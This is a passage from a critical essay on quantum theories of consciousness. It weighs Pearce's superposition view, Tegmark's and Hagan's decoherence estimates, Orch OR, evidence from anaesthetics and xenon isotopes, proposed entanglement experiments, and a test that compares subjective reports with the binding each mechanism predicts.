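Pearce deserves credit for saying in advance what would refute him, but he does not explain how to make the measurement. Physicists have observed interference in molecules of 60 and 70 carbon atoms by sending them through a grating, where each molecule takes several routes that later recombine. A neuron in a network has no such routes. To make "firing" and "resting" interfere, someone would have to recombine the two alternatives, including all the ions that had moved and everything those ions had touched. Pearce admits that the experiment is beyond present technology, partly because nobody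 can cool working neurons to slow their decoherence.

Even the third result would show only that superpositions and synchrony involve the same neurons. That would be a very surprising discovery, but it would leave open whether the network in the dish felt anything.

### Coherent but not entangled

Superposition alone does not join things together, as the case of two qubits showed. Let three neurons respond to a cat's edges, colour and movement, and write 1 for firing and 0 for resting. If all three fire, their state is |111⟩, which is a product state. If each is in its own superposition of firing and resting, the three are coherent but still not entangled. They are entangled in the state

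(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2,

but this combines detecting the whole cat with detecting nothing. It is hard to see why that would be an experience of a cat.

Pearce could reply that all three neurons might definitely fire while the exact positions of their ions remained in superposition and entangled. That is physically reasonable, but the entanglement would then connect the ions' positions, not the edges, the colour and the movement. Those positions could change in countless ways without changing what the person sees. This version therefore does not provide the perfect match Pearce hopes for between the structure of the quantum state and the structure of the experience.

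Large-scale coherence doesn't guarantee entanglement either. In an ideal Bose–Einstein condensate, a very cold gas whose atoms all share one quantum state, the joint state is that one state repeated for each atom. This is a product state relative to the atoms, so they aren't entangled with one another. Real superfluid helium is more complicated because its atoms interact. Pearce is willing to count it as a subject with one simple, unchanging experience. If a subject only had to be a large and lasting quantum state, a flask of superfluid helium would be a much better candidate than a brain.

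### An experience shorter than a femtosecond

Light travels 0.3 micrometres in a femtosecond, which is much less than the width of a neuron's cell body. So nothing that happens during one of Pearce's femtosecond-long states can connect brain areas that are centimetres apart. Any entanglement between those areas must come from earlier interactions, and the surrounding water and ions would have been disrupting it ever since.

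Thoughts and perceptions also seem to take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Pearce himself calls the timescale "wrong by a dozen orders of magnitude or more" by ordinary standards. He compares the mind to a film, in which each frame can be rich and nobody notices the gaps. But a film seems to move because its viewer's brain combines the frames, and Pearce accepts that the mind has no inner viewer. Each frame would therefore have to contain the whole experience of a moving cat. This is conceivable, since a present state can contain traces of the past, as a shift register does. But then no frame takes part in anything we would recognise as thinking. If saying "cat" takes a tenth of a second, between 10¹² and 10¹⁹ frames pass in that time, and ordinary signals between neurons seem to be enough to produce the word.

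Pearce thinks that evolution selected the useful superpositions, which requires them to affect behaviour. He appeals to quantum Darwinism, the physicist Wojciech Zurek's account of how a system's surroundings determine which of its states survive, but this account seems to undermine his view. The states that survive are those the surroundings can record without disturbing them. For a neuron, these are firing and resting, while superpositions of the two disappear.

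Sleep is a further difficulty for Pearce, who says that neurons behave classically in dreamless sleep and form unified states when we are awake. A sleeping brain is about as warm as a waking one and contains similar ions and water, so its superpositions should decohere about as quickly. Something else would have to explain why only the waking brain is conscious, and the obvious candidate is the pattern of activity among neurons.

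### Two estimates of how long coherence lasts

Pearce takes his timescales from Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, who was arguing that the brain is not a quantum computer. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. If the neuron were both firing and resting, those ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once, about 10 nanometres apart. Anything that collides with one of them reveals which side it is on. One ion would lose its coherence in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the first revealing collision comes about a million times sooner:

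τ ≈ 1/(*N* *n* σ *v*) ≈ 10⁻²⁰ seconds,

where *N* is the number of ions in superposition, *n* the density of particles that could hit them, σ the target area that each ion presents and *v* the typical speed. Tegmark left out several other sources of decoherence, so the real time could be even shorter.

Tegmark also estimated how long a quantum superposition would last in microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff had proposed that quantum states in these tubes produce consciousness. Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance, or kink, in two places along a tube at once. He found that the nearest ion outside the tube would destroy this superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The kink takes about 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds to travel along a short tube, which is millions of times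 longer.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that nobody had proposed a superposed kink. In Penrose and Hameroff's theory, the superposition is between two shapes of tubulin, the protein that makes up the tubes. The estimates rest on very different assumptions:

| | Tegmark: neuron | Tegmark: microtubule | Hagan and colleagues: microtubule |
|---|---|---|---|
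| What is in superposition | A million ions | A kink with about 1,000 units of charge | The shapes of tubulin proteins |
| Distance between the alternatives | 10 nanometres | At least 24 nanometres | About the size of an atomic nucleus |
| Effect of the surrounding water and ions on the electrical force | Ignored | Ignored | Weakens it considerably |
| Coherence lasts | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds |

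Hagan and colleagues suggest that a gel of the protein actin and layers of ordered water could shield whole bundles of microtubules, which would extend coherence to between 10 and 100 milliseconds. They also suggest that the cell's energy supply could maintain coherence, as a power source does in a laser.

They are right that Tegmark's kink was not the theory's superposition, but their figures are fragile, because about seven of the eight or nine factors of ten they gain come from the tiny distance between the alternatives. They also say that when tubulin changes shape, its mass moves by roughly a tenth of the radius of half the protein, or about 0.2 nanometres. That is some 200,000 times the distance they use, and using it would shorten the superposition's lifetime in proportion, to less than a billionth of a second. If the alternatives differ by only the width of an atomic nucleus, that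 is far less than the atoms of a warm protein jiggle, and it is unclear how a cell could use the difference.

Hagan and colleagues also object that Tegmark's formula makes coherence shorter at lower temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. But they acknowledge that their corrected formula has the same defect. They add that the formula is valid only when decoherence is faster than everything else in the system, and by their figures decoherence is no longer that fast. So they weaken Tegmark's case about microtubules without showing that coherence lasts for milliseconds.

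Hagan and colleagues agree with Tegmark that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing. Tegmark argued that this matters for microtubules too, because neurons control what we say and do, and any quantum state that affects neurons must interact with them and so decohere along with them. Hagan and colleagues answer that the gel around the microtubules could isolate them while they compute and then liquefy to let information in and out. That is possible in principle, but someone would have to find such a cycle operating at the right speed in living neurons.

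### How large would a microtubule state be?

In Penrose and Hameroff's theory of orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), gravity causes superpositions of tubulin to collapse, and each collapse is a moment of experience. The more mass is in superposition, the sooner it collapses. The time to collapse is roughly ħ/*E*, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two superposed arrangements of matter. For a billion tubulins, Hagan and colleagues calculate a collapse time of half a second. If a tenth of the tubulin in each neuron takes part, a billion tubulins would come from about a thousand neurons.

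By this arithmetic, the theory's quantum state can last as long as a perception or include much of the brain's tubulin, but not both. Supporters of the theory often suggest about 40 collapses a second, or one every 25 milliseconds, which requires 20 times as many tubulins. That corresponds to 20,000 neurons, or about one in four million. If the state were instead spread evenly over the brain, it would include fewer than one tubulin per neuron. If a tenth of the tubulin in every neuron took part, the state would collapse in about six billionths of a second.

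Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, defends Orch OR as a solution to the binding problem. He argues that in classical physics a tornado does nothing beyond what its air molecules do to their neighbours, so a description of the molecules leaves nothing out. By the same reasoning, a classical brain state does nothing as a whole, so a unified experience that accompanied it could have no effects and evolution could not have favoured it. An entangled state cannot be fully described in terms of separate local parts, so Wiest concludes that only an entangled state can be a whole with effects of its own.

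The step about evolution is doubtful. A heart's behaviour follows from that of its cells, yet hearts evolved because they pump blood. A classical brain state could likewise be useful as a whole even though its effects follow from what its cells do. Wiest also accepts that experience neither affects matter nor is affected by it. In his theory, the physical state has the effects and the experience accompanies it. A classical theorist could say the same about organised neural activity. Wiest's case then rests on the resemblance between a unified experience and an entangled state, which matters only if entanglement turns many particles into one individual.

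Wiest argues that a quantum whole has effects as a whole only when it collapses, so a conscious moment needs a collapse, and not every entangled state is conscious. He also relies on collapse to separate one person from another. Everything may be entangled with everything else, but brains supposedly average out the irrelevant connections. Averaging can make a connection too weak to matter, but it does not give the brain a definite state of its own. A collapse might, but Wiest would need to show that it does this for one brain at a time.

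### What anaesthetics show

Anaesthetics offer a way to study what consciousness requires, but evidence that they act on microtubules would not be enough to show that a conscious subject is an entangled whole. Microtubules could matter for anaesthesia without containing any lasting quantum state. Such a state could also exist within single microtubules and never spread between cells. Even if it did spread across the brain, the entangled particles might still be many things with one joint property, as Näger thinks.

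Wiest's laboratory gave rats a drug that enters the brain and binds to microtubules. The treated rats took longer than untreated rats to fall unconscious under the anaesthetic isoflurane. The average difference was 1.9 times the typical variation within a group (Cohen's *d* = 1.9). If the times follow a bell curve, about 97% of treated rats would take longer than the average untreated rat. In a separate study, surgical patients who had taken a chemotherapy drug that stabilises microtubules were slightly resistant to anaesthesia, although such drugs generally enter the brain poorly.

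The rat study is good evidence that microtubules influence how isoflurane works. But mice without working GABA receptors, which respond to one of the brain's main inhibitory chemicals, are somewhat resistant to isoflurane too, and nobody concludes from this that GABA receptors are the seat of consciousness. Microtubules also carry materials around the cell, so a drug that binds to them could change a neuron in many ways. Wiest argues that isoflurane's known effects on synapses don't seem to involve microtubules. This makes one ordinary explanation less likely, but it doesn't favour a quantum state in particular.

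Wiest cites more direct evidence from experiments with light. Microtubules at room temperature showed superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together, and anaesthetics weakened optical effects. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (2026) argues that such results justify measuring coherence in microtubules directly. It also proposes testing whether anaesthetics at clinical doses reduce this collective light emission. *Conscious active inference II* (2025) favours Orch OR but lists a large-scale quantum state in the microtubules of living animals among the things the theory's supporters still need to establish.

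Wiest's boldest evidence comes from a brain-scan study by Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez, who used an unusual form of magnetic resonance imaging that they designed to detect entanglement. They found a signal that resembled the brain's electrical response to heartbeats, differed between sleep and waking, and correlated with short-term memory. They inferred that something in the brain was entangling the nuclear spins of water molecules. Another researcher disputes this, although Wiest points out that the critic offered no classical explanation of the signal. Even if Kerskens and López Pérez are right, a process that can entangle spins in water need not be a single entangled state that covers the brain.

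### Xenon with and without spin

Xenon is an anaesthetic that hardly reacts chemically. Its isotopes have almost identical chemical properties, but they differ slightly in mass and only some have nuclear spin. Li, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each group a different isotope. Xenon is a weak anaesthetic for mice, so they added 0.5% isoflurane. They found the concentration of xenon at which half the mice could no longer turn over when placed on their backs. It was 15% and 16% for the two isotopes without spin, and 22% and 23% for the two with spin.

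It therefore took about 45% more xenon to produce the same effect when the isotope had spin, which makes those isotopes about 30% less potent. Li and colleagues also calculated that, without isoflurane, the isotopes without spin would be needed at concentrations of 70% and 72%, and those with spin at 99% and 105%. The last figure is more than pure xenon could supply at normal pressure. They suggest that xenon with spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its own anesthetic effect.

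Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, offer an explanation that does not mention consciousness. Many biological molecules are chiral, which means that they differ from their mirror images. Electrons with one direction of spin pass through such molecules more easily than electrons with the other, and a spinning nucleus can interact with electrons. In Wang and Ozturk's model, a xenon atom with its spin in one direction reaches the place where it acts faster by a factor

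α = exp(Δ*E*/2*kT*),

and leaves more slowly by the same factor. The reverse is true for the other direction. Here Δ*E* is the energy difference between the two directions, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. Atoms without spin are unaffected. The model reproduces the result in mice, and it works in warm tissue because it does not require long-range coherence.

The model fits what pharmacologists know about xenon. *Xenon and modern anesthesiology* (Teper, Perz et al., 2026) describes xenon's inhibition of NMDA receptors, which help to excite neurons, as a dominant and well-understood mechanism. Spin might affect how easily xenon reaches these receptors. Wang and Ozturk propose testing whether the isotopes inhibit the receptors equally well, and whether they dissolve equally well in membranes made of chiral and non-chiral molecules. They also warn that every interpretation,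 including theirs, depends on whether the result in mice is reproducible. If it is, a quantum property of single atoms affects anaesthesia, which would be an important discovery but would not show whether any two neurons were entangled.

### Connecting a brain to a quantum computer

In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) plan to look for the xenon effect in brain organoids and fruit flies. Brain organoids are pieces of human brain tissue, 2 to 3 millimetres across, grown from stem cells. They can show whether spin changes the activity of neural tissue, but it is unclear whether they are conscious. In the flies, the researchers will measure the pressure at which each xenon isotope stops movement. Flies are cheap enough to test in large numbers, which makes a chance result less likely.

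Neven and colleagues think that a conscious moment occurs when a superposition forms, not when it collapses. Suppose that three entangled qubits are far apart and someone measures one. If only the first qubit measured has an experience, which one has it can depend on how an observer is moving, since observers may disagree about what came first. If all three have an experience at once, they argue, someone could use this to send a message faster than light. Their objection is a problem for Orch OR, though sending a message would also require that a qubit could act on its experience.

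In Neven and colleagues' version, entanglement sets the boundary of an experience, as in Georgiev's rule, but the system experiences only one definite alternative. When three qubits in the state |000⟩ go into a superposition of |100⟩, |010⟩ and |001⟩, they experience one of those three states. For Pearce, by contrast, the superposition itself is the experience. Neven and colleagues also reject collapse, so they need to explain why the entangled system does not keep growing until it includes the room.

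They propose two further experiments. In the first, two qubits interact with a piece of living tissue but not with each other. If the qubits become entangled, the tissue must have carried the entanglement, and no classical description of the tissue can be complete. This would be much stronger evidence than a change in the dose of an anaesthetic, although tissue that can carry entanglement in a laboratory might not use it in a brain.

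The second experiment would entangle a person's brain with a quantum computer. If the conjecture is correct, the person should report richer experiences. An ordinary connection to a camera could also enrich experience, so the control should be a link that carries the same signals without entanglement. A clear difference in the person's reports between the two links would be the best evidence yet that entanglement matters to experience. Neven and colleagues accept that nobody can build the entangled link today, or even say which parts of a neuron it should connect to.

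### Ordinary interaction as the only unity

None of these findings requires a quantum whole, and the conventional explanation of consciousness does not include one. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* (2026) reports an argument by Bernard Baars and David Edelman that conscious and unconscious states differ in the large-scale activity of the cortex and thalamus. They point out that microtubules are also present in plant cells and in parts of the brain that do not contribute to consciousness. On this view, anaesthetics work by disrupting communication between brain areas, whichever molecules they bind to.

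Disorders of perception fit this explanation. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia cannot see motion. Pearce uses both to show how valuable binding is. But both conditions typically follow damage to particular brain areas, which destroys cells and their connections. There is no reason to think it changes how fast the surviving tissue decoheres.

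Tegmark denies that there is a binding problem. A guitar string's vibration belongs to the whole string, although the string is made of atoms, and he thinks thoughts are similar patterns in a network of neurons. Hagan and colleagues reply that such a pattern is only a convenient description of local events, and that whether a subject exists cannot depend on how someone describes a brain. They are right about the subject, but a string's vibration also exists whether or not anyone describes it, as does a glider in the Game of Life.

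The conventional view explains access unity but not why there is any experience at all. A quantum state alone would not explain that either. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that quantum processes are physical events and "do not entail subjectivity on their own." It also notes that Orch OR has no rule for which collapse would feel like seeing red. Pearce avoids part of this objection by assuming that everything physical is experience, but a classical panpsychist could make the same assumption.

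Pearce says that if his experiment fails, so does his attempt to save physicalism. A less drastic possibility is that physicalism is true and a subject can be a composite that depends on its neurons.

### Comparing what people report with what each mechanism would bind

The FQxI essay, which argued that classical physics cannot explain how we have several things in mind at once, ends with a test that could count against classical and quantum mechanisms alike. Researchers would record what many people said they were conscious of at particular moments, and would measure and simulate their brains in detail. They would then calculate which pieces of information each proposed mechanism would bind together at each moment, and compare the results with the reports.

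Suppose someone reports seeing a red book and hearing a bird. A rule that binds all neurons firing in synchrony might bind too much, because it could include activity in the cerebellum that happened to have the same rhythm but that the person was not conscious of. A chain of neurons firing in a loop might include the activity for the book but not for the bird, and so bind too little. Even if nobody could work out the exact contents of an experience, there would be evidence against a mechanism if it predicted the richest experiences when people reported almost nothing.

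The essay cites an estimate that scientists will be able to measure and simulate a whole human brain, neuron by neuron, in 20 to 40 years. Maps have grown from a few hundred neurons in a worm in the 1980s to 200,000 cells in the mouse cortex in the 2020s. Finding quantum mechanisms might not require a complete map. If simulations showed that the necessary states could survive only in certain small regions, researchers could concentrate on those.

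The test relies on reports, which are less trustworthy when someone has altered the brain. If engineers replaced the fibres between the two hemispheres with an artificial device, the person might still describe a unified experience whether or not there was one. The essay therefore recommends studying brains in their natural state. Even in those brains, Sperling's letter experiments suggest that people may experience more at once than they can report, so a mechanism that binds more than people report might still be correct.

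The comparison also cannot distinguish between mechanisms that bind the same contents. Pearce predicts that his superpositions involve exactly the neurons that fire in synchrony. Someone who thinks synchrony alone is enough to bind the contents would predict the same reports in every case, so only a physical measurement, such as Pearce's interference experiment, could show whether the superpositions exist.
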